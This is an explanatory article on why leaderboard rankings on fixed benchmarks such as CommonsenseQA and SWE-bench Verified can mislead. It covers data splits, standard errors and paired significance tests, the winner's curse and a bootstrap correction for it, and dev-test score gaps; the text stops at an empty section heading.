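# How leaderboard comparisons on fixed benchmarks can mislead: dev-test gaps, ensembles, training variance and human baselines

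## What does a benchmark leaderboard show, and what is it taken to show?

In artificial intelligence research, a benchmark is a fixed set of questions with reference answers and a rule for scoring. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their score on a benchmark. Research groups can compare their systems by running them on the same questions, without having to rebuild a rival's. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critical studies, notes that developers may also run benchmarks regularly while they build a model, to track its performance.

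Multiple-choice benchmarks usually report accuracy, the share of questions on which the system picks the reference answer. A leaderboard row therefore records how often one system agreed with one answer key. Most readers, however, want to know which of two systems is better, and they judge that by the order of the rows.

### The making of CommonsenseQA

In *CommonsenseQA*, Talmor, Herzig and colleagues (2018) set out to write questions that people find easy but that a program cannot answer by word association alone. They started from ConceptNet, a knowledge graph whose nodes are everyday concepts and whose links each name a relation between two concepts. One link records that a gambler is capable of losing money. The team kept 236,208 of ConceptNet's 32 million links, covering 22 relations, and sorted them into groups of three. Each group connects one source concept to three target concepts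 by the same relation. In the paper's example, the source concept is "river" and the targets are "waterfall", "bridge" and "valley", which are all things located at a river.

A crowd worker then saw the four concepts and wrote three questions, one for each target. Each question had to mention the source concept and have only one of the three targets as its answer. For "bridge", the worker wrote "Where can I stand on a river to see water falling without getting wet?" The other two targets, "waterfall" and "valley", became wrong options, or distractors. Workers added two more distractors to each question, one picked from ConceptNet ("stream") and one they made up ("bottom"). With five options, a system that guesses at random gets about 20%.

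Two other workers checked each question, and the team kept it if at least one of them chose the intended answer. This left 12,247 of the 16,242 questions, and the public release has 12,102. Ten of the 122 contributors wrote more than 85% of the questions.

Scores depend heavily on the distractors, the wrong answers offered with each question. When Talmor and colleagues replaced the hard distractors with random ConceptNet entries, their best system's accuracy on the same questions rose from 55.9% to 92.3%. Each figure therefore measures how well the system chooses among a particular set of options, not how much common sense it has.

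### Training, development and test questions

That best system was BERT-large, a language model from Google that had already learned from a large body of text. Talmor and colleagues trained it further on CommonsenseQA's own questions, a step known as fine-tuning. To make this possible without giving away the exam, the makers of a benchmark divide its questions into three sets:

- The training set comes with answers, and the system learns from it.
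- The development set, or dev set, also comes with answers, but developers keep it out of training. They use it to choose settings and to pick among trained models. Many papers call it the validation set.
- The test set supplies the final score.

Sap, Rashkin and colleagues (2019) followed the standard routine in *SocialIQA*. They tried all 27 combinations of three learning rates, three batch sizes and three training lengths, chose the combination with the highest accuracy on the dev set, and reported its test score.

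*KagNet* (2019), an early entrant on the CommonsenseQA leaderboard, gives the official split of the 12,102 released questions as 9,741 for training, 1,221 for development and 1,140 for testing. It lists BERT-large at 56.7% on this split. The 55.9% just mentioned comes from Talmor and colleagues' own random split of their 12,247 questions. GPT, an early language model from OpenAI, scored 45.5% on that random split, and Talmor and colleagues report 88.9% for humans alongside these scores.

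Anyone can download the test questions, but the organisers keep the answers. Under the rules on the benchmark's official page, Tel-Aviv University's *Question Answering Challenge Targeting Commonsense Knowledge*, developers run their system themselves and e-mail its predictions to two of the benchmark's authors. The authors score them at most once every two weeks and request a paper or a short anonymous report before adding a row to the leaderboard. Other organisers use an automatic server. For Google's Natural Questions benchmark, developers submit the system instead of its predictions, and Google runs it for up to 24 hours and compares the output with hidden answers.

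Hidden answers keep developers from training on the test set, and the two-week wait keeps them from using it as a second dev set. Newer benchmarks go further. *NitiBench+* (2026), a set of Thai legal questions, has a test set of 500 items that stays private, a public validation set of 498, and 672 more items in reserve in case the test set leaks.

### Five other commonsense benchmarks

CommonsenseQA belongs to a family of benchmarks from 2018 and 2019, which share its multiple-choice form and often appear beside it in the same papers:

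- **HellaSwag**, by Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2019), in *HellaSwag*, has 70,000 items, each with the start of a video caption or how-to article and four possible continuations, three of them machine-written.
- **Social IQA**, by Sap and colleagues, has 37,588 three-option questions about people's motives, feelings and likely next steps in social situations.
- **Cosmos QA**, by Huang, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *Cosmos QA*, has 35,588 four-option questions about what lies behind events in personal blog posts.
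- **PIQA**, by Bisk, Zellers and colleagues (2019), in *PIQA*, has about 21,000 questions that pair a practical goal with two ways of reaching it, one of which would fail or work less well.
- **WinoGrande**, by Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019), in *WinoGrande*, has 43,972 sentences with a blank that one of two names or nouns must fill.

Their test sets run from 1,767 questions for WinoGrande to about 10,000 for HellaSwag. CommonsenseQA's, at 1,140, is the smallest of the six.

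### From a row in the table to a better model

*QA-GNN* (2021), which introduced a method of the same name, reprints part of the CommonsenseQA leaderboard as it stood at the time. Some of the rows, in order of score:

| System | Test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| UnifiedQA | 79.1 |
| Albert (ensemble) | 76.5 |
| RoBERTa + QA-GNN | 76.1 |
| Albert + PG | 75.6 |
| RoBERTa + MHGRN | 75.4 |
| RoBERTa + KEDGN (ensemble) | 74.4 |
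| RoBERTa | 72.1 |

When a leaderboard places system A above system B, readers naturally infer that A is the better model. That inference is sound only if both systems answered the same questions from the same split, both used the same number of models to produce each answer, and A's lead is too large to be explained by luck. Comparing either system with people also requires a human baseline from a comparable test.

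Even systems on the same leaderboard may not have answered the same questions. Tel-Aviv University's *CommonsenseQA LeaderBoard* once had a separate table for version 1.0 of the benchmark, which offered three options instead of the current five, so random guessing would have scored 33%. In the current version, four of the five options come from ConceptNet and a worker invented the fifth. The organisers warn that a system that uses ConceptNet may be able to rule out the invented option, which would leave it only four to choose from. They mark such systems with an asterisk and no longer accept new ones. QA-GNN uses ConceptNet, while plain RoBERTa, a language model with nothing added, does not. Part of the four-point gap between them could therefore come from an easier task, but the table doesn't show how much.

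The use of several different splits also causes confusion. Talmor and colleagues divided their questions once at random, which is the official split, and once so that no source concept appears in more than one set. BERT-large scored 55.9% on the random split and 63.6% on the other. Because each official score takes two weeks, *KagNet* used 1,241 of the official training questions as an "in-house" test set, which later papers adopted. *QA-GNN* therefore reports two test scores, 73.4% in-house and 76.1% official. The 2.7-point difference between them is larger than the gap between second and sixth place in the table above.

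Other papers skip the test set. *Subgraph Retrieval Enhanced by Graph-Text Alignment for Commonsense Question Answering* (2024) submitted its CommonsenseQA predictions to the official leaderboard but reported development accuracy for Social IQA and PIQA because their test answers were unavailable. According to *WinoWhat* (2025), researchers do the same with WinoGrande for the same reason. EvalScope, a software package for testing language models, uses CommonsenseQA's 1,221 validation questions by default, so its CommonsenseQA scores and those on the old leaderboard come from tests that share no questions.

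The word "ensemble" in two of the rows means that several trained networks answered each question together. The systems in the rows without that label also differ from one another. UnifiedQA has 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), about 30 times as many as QA-GNN, and its makers trained it on more data. *QA-GNN* claims the top performance only after setting aside the ensembles and the much larger system. This is a fair way to compare methods, but it changes the order of the leaderboard. The original order is the better guide for a reader who wants the most accurate system available, whatever its size.

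The test has 1,140 questions, so each is worth a little under 0.09 points. The Albert ensemble's 0.4-point lead over QA-GNN is about five questions, and Albert + PG leads RoBERTa + MHGRN by two or three. Whether leads this small reflect more than luck depends on the standard error, the typical distance between a measured score and the score that an unlimited supply of similar questions would give.

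Human scores are even harder to compare, because people do not take these tests the way systems do. For example, Bisk and colleagues measured human performance only on PIQA's development questions, while the systems in the same table also have test scores.

### Better at what?

Even if all of this holds, the conclusion covers only one set of questions, and "the better model" usually means more than that. The papers behind CommonsenseQA and four related benchmarks allow a rough check of whether the conclusion extends to other sets, because all five fine-tuned the original GPT and BERT-large and reported test accuracy for both.

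| Benchmark | Chance (%) | GPT (%) | BERT-large (%) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos QA | 25 | 54.4 | 67.1 | Huang and colleagues |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 45.5 | 55.9 | Talmor and colleagues |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 41.7 | 47.3 | Zellers and colleagues |
| Social IQA | 33.3 | 63.0 | 64.5 | Sap and colleagues |
| PIQA | 50 | 69.2 | 66.8 | Bisk and colleagues |

BERT-large scores highest on four of the five benchmarks, so a reader who had seen only the CommonsenseQA result would have guessed the winner correctly on most of the others. The size of the lead would have been a poor guide, because it ranges from 12.7 points to 1.5, and on PIQA BERT-large falls behind. Bisk and colleagues were not surprised by the PIQA result, because they had used BERT-large to find and remove questions that were too easy for it, which made the benchmark especially hard for that model. They also found BERT's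 fine-tuning unstable. Zellers and colleagues also used BERT-large to filter HellaSwag, but it still came first there.

HellaSwag was a response to people reading too much into scores on an earlier benchmark, SWAG, which had the same task of choosing what happens next. When BERT passed 86% on SWAG, close to the human 88%, a New York Times article carried the headline "finally, a machine that can finish your sentence". Zellers and colleagues then built HellaSwag with better machine-written wrong endings, and BERT-large fell to 47.3%. A copy trained on SWAG and tested on HellaSwag got 34.6%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The best system before BERT also fell, from 59% to 33.3%. BERT therefore still ranked above the older system on the new questions, but the high score behind the headline did not carry over.

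### Who relies on the order

Researchers rely on leaderboard rankings to show that a new method works. *KagNet* claimed the best result so far on CommonsenseQA, with 58.9% on the official test set. The next-best system in its table had 58.2%, a difference of about eight questions. Researchers also use rankings to choose models for their own work. *The Trust Paradox* (2026) reports interviews with eight computer scientists, all of whom doubted that leaderboards were reliable but still used rankings to narrow their choice. That is a small sample, but *More than Marketing?* (2024) found something similar in 19 interviews with people in research, product and policy work. The interviewees were comfortable using benchmarks to compare models, but those in product and policy often found them insufficient for a real decision.

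A company may use a leaderboard to decide which model to buy. A commentary in Fortune (2025) warned that companies that rely on leaderboards alone risk wasted budgets and errors specific to their field. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) cautions on statistical grounds that a buyer who goes by raw rank expects too much of the top model and treats the order of the models as settled when the results don't establish it.

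Public bodies use the same kind of evidence. Eriksson and colleagues list where the European Union's AI Act depends on benchmarks, which they expect to help show that high-risk systems meet the law's requirements on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to help decide which general-purpose models pose a systemic risk. Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), concludes that the leading companies are converging, because four of them were within 25 rating points of each other in March 2026. Those ratings come from Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes rather than against a fixed answer key. The French government has run a vote-based leaderboard since November 2025 and updates it weekly. Its makers write in *compar:IA* (2026) that the votes depend on who chooses to take part and what they ask, and that readers should treat the rankings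 as indicative.

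## How large a lead can the test questions resolve?

The Albert ensemble leads QA-GNN on the CommonsenseQA leaderboard by about five questions out of 1,140. If the crowd workers had written a different 1,140 questions by the same method, both scores would have been slightly different, and QA-GNN might have finished ahead. To judge that risk, statisticians treat the test questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. Miller (2024) works out what this assumption implies for language models in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.

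The error here comes only from which questions ended up in the test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls it "data noise" to distinguish it from changes in a system's answers when someone retrains or reruns it. Running a system many times on the same questions does not reduce data noise.

### The standard error of one score

Suppose a system would answer a share p of the unlimited supply correctly. On one randomly drawn question it scores 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1 − p. The variance of that score, meaning its average squared distance from p, is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², which simplifies to p(1 − p). The variances of independent questions add up, so the number of correct answers out of n has variance np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The standard error is the square root of what remains:

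standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The true level p is unknown, so the formula uses the measured accuracy instead. For a system near 89% on CommonsenseQA's 1,140 test questions, the standard error is √(0.89 × 0.11/1,140), or about 0.9 percentage points. For a system near 79% on a test of 500 questions, it is about 1.8 points. A measured score falls within 1.96 standard errors of the true level about 95% of the time. The 89% is therefore compatible with a true level from about 87.2% to 90.8%, and the 79% with one from about 75.5% to 82.5%. Because n is under a square root, halving the standard error takes four times as many questions.

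The formula assumes that questions are drawn independently, which isn't true of many benchmarks. DROP, a reading test, asks several questions about each passage, so a system that misreads one passage can lose several points at once. When Miller allowed for this using real model scores, the standard error on DROP was 3.05 times as large as the formula gives. On MGSM, which repeats the same maths questions in several languages, it was 1.88 times as large. CommonsenseQA may have a milder form of the problem, since a few people wrote most of its questions.

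### Comparing two systems on the same questions

Systems on a leaderboard answer the same questions, so a hard set lowers both scores together, and much of the error cancels in the difference between them. Combining their standard errors as √(SE₁² + SE₂²) overstates the error in that difference, because the formula assumes the two systems answered different questions. For two systems near 89% on CommonsenseQA, it gives 1.3 points, so a lead would have to reach about 2.6 points, or 29 questions, to be significant at the usual 95% level.

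McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, makes use of this. Each question falls into one of four groups: both systems right, both wrong, only A right, or only B right. The first two groups add nothing to the difference between the scores. Call the sizes of the other two b and c. A's lead is b − c questions, and if the systems are equally good, each of the b + c questions on which they differ is like a toss of a fair coin. The lead then has a typical size of √(b + c) questions from luck alone, and the test compares it with that figure:

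z = (b − c)/√(b + c)

If two systems were equally good, a value above 1.96 or below -1.96 would occur less than 5% of the time, which is the conventional threshold for statistical significance.

Suppose systems A and B differ on 100 of the 1,140 questions, with A right on 53 and B on 47. A leads by 6 questions, or about half a point. Luck alone typically produces a lead of √100 = 10 questions, so z is 0.6, and two equally good systems would show a gap at least this large more than half the time. For z to reach 2, A would need to win about 60 to 40. That lead of 20 questions, or 1.75 points, is well below the 29 questions that the unpaired method requires.

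For small leads an exact version of the test is safer, because it calculates the coin-toss probabilities directly instead of approximating them with a bell curve. Under this test, a lead of five questions can never be significant at the 5% level. Even if the two systems differed on only five questions and A won all of them, five fair coins all land the same way one time in 16, or 6.25% of the time. The Albert ensemble's lead over QA-GNN is therefore not significant, whatever the size of the test set. *KagNet*'s lead of about eight questions could be significant only if it and the runner-up differed on about a dozen questions, which is hard to believe of two systems that each got more than 450 wrong.

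Some leads on the same table are large enough for the test questions to resolve. UnifiedQA beat plain RoBERTa by seven points, or about 80 questions. The two made about 556 errors between them, so they differed on at most that many questions, and even then z would be 3.4. For leads in between, whether the test can resolve them depends on how often the two systems disagreed, which a table of total scores doesn't show.

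### The chance of detecting a real difference

A lead that fails the test may still be real. If A's true lead is exactly 20 questions, its measured lead will be below 20 about half the time, and the test won't detect it. Statistical power is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size, and researchers conventionally aim for 80%. For 80% power, the true lead must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.80 in total. In the example above, that is 28 questions, or 2.5 points.

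The formula for the smallest lead that a test detects 80% of the time is 2.80 × √(d/n), where d is the share of questions on which the two systems differ. For CommonsenseQA's 1,140 questions it works out as follows:

| Questions on which the systems differ | Smallest significant lead | True lead detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 12 questions (1.1 points) | 15 questions (1.3 points) |
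| 60 | 16 questions (1.4 points) | 22 questions (1.9 points) |
| 100 | 20 questions (1.75 points) | 28 questions (2.5 points) |
| 200 | 28 questions (2.5 points) | 40 questions (3.5 points) |

Miller also solves the formula for the number of questions a test needs. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions, under assumptions that correspond to two systems differing on 11% of the questions, and Miller suggests that new benchmarks have at least 1,000. A shorter test can also miss a real improvement. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) points out that a finding of "no significant difference" on a 200-question test of video understanding establishes very little.

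Low power also exaggerates the leads that pass the significance test. Suppose A's true lead is 10 questions and the systems differ on 100. The measured lead reaches the 20 needed to pass only about one time in six, and it is then at least twice the true lead. If a field publishes only significant gains from tests that are too small, many of the gains it publishes will be exaggerated.

### What audits of published leads found

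Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, checked how the gains that researchers claimed compared with what the tests could detect. They collected 57 claims of improvement from 14 papers that used GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests. They estimated how often systems disagree from the answers of ten strong models, and then calculated the smallest gain over the best existing system that each test would detect 80% of the time. A selection of their results:

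| Test | Questions | Smallest detectable gain (points) | Average claimed gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 5.26 | 1.72 |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 1.62 | 0.63 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 1.02 | 0.57 |
| RTE | 3,000 | 1.23 | 3.89 |
| MNLI (matched) | 9,796 | 0.67 | 0.97 |
| QQP | 390,965 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

On the three smallest tests, typical claimed improvements were well below the smallest the test could reliably detect. CommonsenseQA's test set is smaller than all of these except WNLI's. Most of the papers reported no significance test on the test set, so Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant.

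Recent audits of language-model leaderboards had the models' answers to each question and could run paired tests directly. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared five open models of similar size on four benchmarks, which gives 40 pairwise comparisons. Kotawala counts a gap as resolved if the benchmark is large enough to detect a gap of that size 80% of the time, which is stricter than requiring statistical significance. Eleven of the 40 gaps were unresolved, including all seven of 2 points or less and four of the ten between 2 and 5 points. All 23 larger gaps were resolved. By the unpaired formula, the benchmarks would typically have needed about twice as many questions to resolve the same gaps.

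A longer test does not settle every comparison either. MMLU-Pro has 12,032 exam-style questions in 14 subjects, yet Kotawala found that four of the nine gaps between neighbours in its top ten were unresolved, or six after allowing for the grouping of questions by subject. One of the two added gaps was 6.6 points, but most of that lead came from particular subjects, so a benchmark with a different mix of subjects might have shown a much smaller one.

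Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, compared neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked 395 models by their average score on six benchmarks. Of the 394 leads, 391 were too small to be significant, and the median lead was only 0.17 standard errors. This is consistent with Kotawala's result, though it sounds far worse, because neighbouring scores are bound to be close when 395 models share one scale, and little can be inferred from them about models 50 places apart.

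Comparisons between well-known models are more reliable. *The Verification Tax* (2026) used published scores to make 64 pairwise comparisons among seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on four benchmarks. It classes 23% of the comparisons as unverifiable or marginal. The problem was worst on small tests. On GPQA Diamond, which has 198 hard science questions, the scores could not distinguish the models in any of the three pairs.

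Small leads also depend on the kinds of question in the test. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) rescored models with a mix of questions chosen to avoid favouring any model family. On four of five benchmarks, models within one point of each other and from different families swapped places more often with this mix than with random mixes. The overall rankings stayed stable.

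Testing many pairs makes it more likely that some will differ significantly by chance. A table of ten systems contains 45 pairs, and even if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would show a significant difference at the 5% level. The standard remedy is to require stronger evidence for each pair as the number of tests grows. When Kotawala did this for the 40 pairs, the number of unresolved pairs rose from 11 to 14. *evalci* (2026), a software package for comparing language models, tests every pair by default and corrects for all of them, which stops users from reporting only the favorable comparisons.

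Benchmark makers can do this arithmetic before they publish a ranking. *PolyRoute* (2026) introduces a 322-question benchmark in twelve languages and states the smallest difference it can detect. Its top five fine-tuned systems differ from one another on an average of 3.6% of the questions, so under its makers' strict 1% threshold, the test can resolve a gap of about 3.6 points. The largest gap among the five is only 2.8 points. Each language has only about 26 questions, so the makers do not rank systems by language.

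### The winner's curse

The top score on a leaderboard tends to overstate the winning system's true level, because a system is more likely to come first when the questions happen to suit it. This happens even though each score, taken on its own, is as likely to be too high as too low. Economists named this effect the winner's curse after auctions for oil leases, in which the company that most overestimated a field's value tended to win.

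*SOTA or Luck?* gives an example of two systems, with true accuracies of 50.0% and 50.5%, that both take a 500-question test. Over 3,000 simulated tests, the winner's score averaged 51.5%, but its true accuracy averaged only 50.3%, so the score was about 1.2 points too high. The worse system won 43% of the time. When the true gap was 10 points, the effect almost disappeared, because the better system could win without luck.

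This inflation arises even if every developer submits one system, once, to an unseen test. Choosing the best of several training runs on the development set separately biases the development score upward.

### Correcting the winner's score

The November 2026 paper behind that example proposes a way to estimate the inflation from a leaderboard's own results. Its main case is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues from 12 code repositories. Each entry pairs a language model with software that lets it edit code, and scores 1 for each issue it fixes and 0 otherwise. The paper uses a February 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard with 173 entries, two of which are tied for first place at 79.2%.

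The method is a form of bootstrap, a technique that imitates drawing new tests by drawing repeatedly from the existing one. It starts from a grid with a row for each of the 500 issues and a column for each of the 173 entries:

1. Draw 268 rows at random, returning each row to the pool after drawing it, so that some issues appear more than once. A row brings all 173 results with it, so an issue that is hard for every entry stays hard for every entry.
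2. Score all the entries on the drawn rows and rank them again.
3. Take the entry that now ranks first and subtract its score on all 500 issues from its score on the draw. The result is usually positive, because the draw favoured whichever entry won it. Do the same for every other rank.
4. Repeat this 5,000 times and average the differences at each rank.
5. Multiply each average by √(268/500), or about 0.73, because scores on 268 issues are noisier than scores on 500.
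6. Subtract the result from the published score at that rank.

The method treats the full set of 500 issues as the unknown truth and each draw from it as a published benchmark. It is called an "m-out-of-N bootstrap" because each draw takes m rows (268) from N (500). The usual bootstrap would draw 500 rows, but it handles near-ties badly. Two equally good entries almost always have slightly different scores, and the usual bootstrap treats that difference as real. Smaller draws are noisier, and the extra noise swamps such small differences, so equal entries can trade places as they would on new tests. The researchers set m to N^0.9, rounded down, before looking at the results.

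The correction for first place alone is 1.12 points. Two entries share the top score, so each gets the average of the corrections for first and second place, 0.90 points, which lowers both from 79.2% to 78.3%.

During 2025 the top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points. Seven of those gains were smaller than the 0.90-point correction, though the comparison is rough because the correction was calculated for the 2026 leaders and each earlier record-holder's score had some inflation of its own. These seven gains also can't pass the paired test, because each amounts to at most four of the 500 issues, and a gain that small can never be significant at the 5% level.

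### Rank intervals and tiers

The same 5,000 draws also show how stable each entry's rank is. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of them, and the third-placed entry, which had fixed two fewer issues, came first in 26.4%. For each entry, *SOTA or Luck?* reports an interval of ranks that leaves out the most extreme 10% of draws at each end. The interval is 1 to 6 for both leaders and 2 to 13 for the fourth-placed entry.

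To form tiers, the researchers start at the top of the table and keep adding entries as long as all their intervals share at least one rank. The first tier of SWE-bench Verified contains 13 of the 173 entries, and all 13 intervals include sixth place. A buyer who considers only the top system therefore ignores up to a dozen others that the test can't clearly separate from it.

The first tier's size of 13 entries depends on how the analysis is done, however. Using intervals that cover 95% of the draws instead of 80% enlarges the tier to 24 entries. Grouping issues from the same repository, so that their results vary together, shrinks it to four. Grouping barely changes the estimated inflation of the top score, which goes from 1.12 to 1.16 points, so that estimate is more robust than the tier size.

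The researchers applied the method to 14 benchmarks, and the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. It exceeded 1 point on seven of them, and on 12 the first tier held more than one entry. Six of the 14:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Top score (%) | Correction (points) | Entries in first tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildBench v2 | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 0.09 | 2 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 79.2 | 0.90 | 13 |
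| SWE-bench Multilingual | 300 | 14 | 72.7 | 1.50 | 9 |
| Tau2 Telecom | 114 | 7 | 98.2 | 0.18 | 1 |
| Tau2 Airline | 50 | 7 | 69.0 | 3.07 | 5 |
| LiveBench instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 3.86 | 19 |

The two tests with 50 tasks have the largest corrections. Tau2 Telecom has only 114 tasks, but its leader is far enough ahead that luck had little to do with its ranking.

### How well the correction works

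To check the method against real data, the researchers randomly split each benchmark's tasks into two halves, 200 times. Each time, they ranked the entries on one half and scored the winner on the other. Averaged over the 14 benchmarks, the winner's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points. The correction reduced this error to 0.73 points. Both figures are larger than those for the full benchmarks because each half has only half the tasks.

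The average combines uneven results. On SWE-bench Verified, the error fell from 1.96 points to 0.18. On LiveBench's instruction-following test, it fell from 7.83 to 3.22, which is still large. On Tau2 Airline, the correction turned an overstatement of 4.35 points into an understatement of 1.59.

The researchers also simulated 100 benchmarks modelled on SWE-bench Verified, for which they knew every entry's true level. The correction cut the average inflation of the winner's score from 1.41 points to 0.21, compared with 0.46 for the usual bootstrap. The typical error of a single winning score fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the correction removes most of the average bias but not the luck of a particular test. So 78.3% is a fairer estimate than 79.2%, but still an imprecise one.

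*SOTA or Luck?* reports several limits of its method. The mathematical proof assumes that entries fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between the groups, which real systems only approximate. When the leader really is ahead, the method tends to correct too much. In the two-system example with a 10-point gap, it subtracts 0.18 points where the true inflation is under 0.01. The correction also depends on the number of rows per draw. Smaller draws would have raised the first-place correction for SWE-bench Verified to as much as 1.91 points, so the published figure is at the cautious end.

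The method also takes the recorded answers as given, so it does not cover how they might change if the systems ran again. Nor does it cover the effects of test questions leaking into training data, developers tuning their systems to the benchmark, or companies publishing only their good results. Yang and Chen examine one form of selective publication, in which a company privately tests many versions of a model and submits the best. Only three of their 394 leads passed an ordinary statistical test, and only one remains after a simple correction that assumes 27 private versions, the number Meta tested before one release.

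Adding tasks reduces the inflation slowly because, like the standard error, it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of tasks. The researchers estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 issues, five times as many as it has, to reduce the expected inflation of the top score to half a point. Reducing it to a tenth of a point would take about 63,000.

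## Why do systems score higher on the development set than on the test set?

Many papers report scores on both the development and test sets, and on CommonsenseQA the development score is usually several points higher. The dev-test gap is a system's development accuracy minus its test accuracy. RoBERTa gets 78.5% on the development set and 72.1% on the hidden test set, a gap of 6.4 points. That is larger than the 4.7 points between first and sixth place in the part of the leaderboard shown earlier, so comparing one system's development score with another's test score can easily put the two in the wrong order.

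### Published gaps on CommonsenseQA

A gap between development and test scores is meaningful only if both belong to the same system, and published tables sometimes pair scores from different systems. In *FreeLB*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019) trained RoBERTa with small disturbances added to its input. They report 78.81% on the development set and 72.2% on the test set, but these scores came from two different models. According to a note under their table, the model that scored 78.81% on the development set scored 71.84% on the test set, and the one that scored 72.19% on the test set scored 78.64% on the development set.

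A similar mistake is easy to make with DEKCOR, which Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2020) describe in *Fusing Context Into Knowledge Graph for Commonsense Question Answering*. The system adds dictionary definitions and ConceptNet links to each question. Its development score of 84.7% comes from a comparison of single-model variants, but its highest test score, 83.3%, comes from an ensemble of seven networks. A single network scored 80.7% on the test set, so the gap is 4.0 points, not 1.4. Xu and colleagues do not state whether the two single-network scores came from the same training run.

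*Improving Commonsense Question Answering by Graph-based Iterative Retrieval over Multiple Knowledge Sources* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2020) lists development and test scores for 13 systems, but some of the pairs look doubtful. Two systems have the same development score, 78.42%. A third has a test score of 68.4%, but other papers give 73.3% for a system of the same name. The most reliable pairs come from notes that developers submitted with their systems, such as *Model Details* for DREAM, which searches Wikipedia for help with each question, and *RoBERTa + CSPT (single model)*. The table below leaves out the doubtful pairs.

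| System | Dev (%) | Test (%) | Gap (points) | Source of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KagNet | 64.5 | 58.9 | 5.6 | Its own paper |
| DREAM | 73.0 | 66.9 | 6.1 | Submission note |
| RoBERTa + CSPT | 76.2 | 69.6 | 6.6 | Submission note |
| RoBERTa | 78.5 | 72.1 | 6.4 | Zhu and colleagues, who give 78.43 for dev |
| RoBERTa + FreeLB | 78.8 | 71.8 | 7.0 | Its own paper |
| XLNet + Graph Reasoning | 79.3 | 75.3 | 4.0 | Chen and colleagues |
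| DREAM (ensemble) | 81.6 | 73.3 | 8.3 | Submission note |
| ALBERT (ensemble) | 83.7 | 76.5 | 7.2 | Chen and colleagues |
| DEKCOR | 84.7 | 80.7 | 4.0 | Its own paper, in separate tables |
| Chen and colleagues' system | 87.4 | 80.3 | 7.1 | Its own paper |

The gaps between development and test scores range from 4.0 to 8.3 points and average 6.2. They change the ranking very little, since 42 of the 45 pairs of systems have the same order on both sets. In the clearest exception, the DREAM ensemble leads XLNet + Graph Reasoning by 2.3 points on the development set but trails it by 2.0 on the test set.

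### Selection on the development set

Developers usually train many versions of a model with different settings and random seeds, then keep the one that scores highest on the development set. That score is likely to be too high because picking the highest score favors versions that got lucky on those questions, an effect called the winner's curse. The test score doesn't have this bias if nobody used the test questions to choose the model.

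Suppose k runs are equally good and their development scores scatter around the true level in a bell curve with standard deviation σ. On average, the best score then exceeds the true level by c(k) × σ, where

c(k) = k ∫ x φ(x) Φ(x)^(k−1) dx

Here φ(x) is the height of the standard bell curve at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a run scores below x. The formula weights each value x by the chance that one run scores x and the other k − 1 score lower. For three runs it gives 3/(2√π), or about 0.85.

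The next table converts this to points for two values of σ. *Scalable Multi-Hop Relational Reasoning for Knowledge-Aware Question Answering* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2020) reports the smaller, a spread of 0.45 points across four RoBERTa runs on CommonsenseQA's development set. The larger, 1.2 points, is the standard error of a score near 78.5% on 1,221 questions. Equally good runs would vary that much only if their errors were independent, as if each run had answered a different set of questions, but retrained copies of a model make many of the same mistakes.

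| Runs (k) | c(k) | Excess if σ = 0.45 (points) | Excess if σ = 1.2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 1.63 | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 48 | 2.23 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.1 | 3.0 |

RoBERTa's developers ran 100 trials with different learning rates, batch sizes, training lengths and seeds, and submitted the model with the best development score. By this estimate, selection explains about 1 point of the 6.4-point gap, and at most 3 points. Developers also often save each run at its peak development score, which adds candidates. But c(k) grows very slowly, so even 1,000 independent candidates would raise the maximum only to 3.9 points. If some runs are truly better than others, the part of their lead that comes from being better carries over to the test set and does not widen the gap.

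The estimate assumes that developers choose from a fixed list of candidates. A team that studies its system's mistakes on the development set and redesigns the system to fix them can fit that set more closely than the estimate predicts.

Other teams' results also suggest an effect of a point or two. Zhu and colleagues got 77.56% on the development set when they trained RoBERTa themselves, and *KagNet* reports 77.47%. *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) reports 76.7% as the best of three seeds. These scores are 0.9 to 1.8 points below the result of the 100-trial search, although the search may also have found better settings.

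Most of CommonsenseQA's gap probably has a cause specific to that benchmark, because users of other benchmarks also select on the development set and often see smaller gaps. Zhu and colleagues report that RoBERTa scores 85.70% on the development set and 85.24% on the test set of RACE, a benchmark of reading questions from school exams. On both parts of ARC, a set of school science questions, their plain RoBERTa has a gap of under 0.3 points. All four systems on UT Austin's leaderboard for CREAK, a benchmark of true-or-false claims, have test scores within 0.6 points of their development scores, and the top system scores slightly higher on the test set.

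### Differences in difficulty

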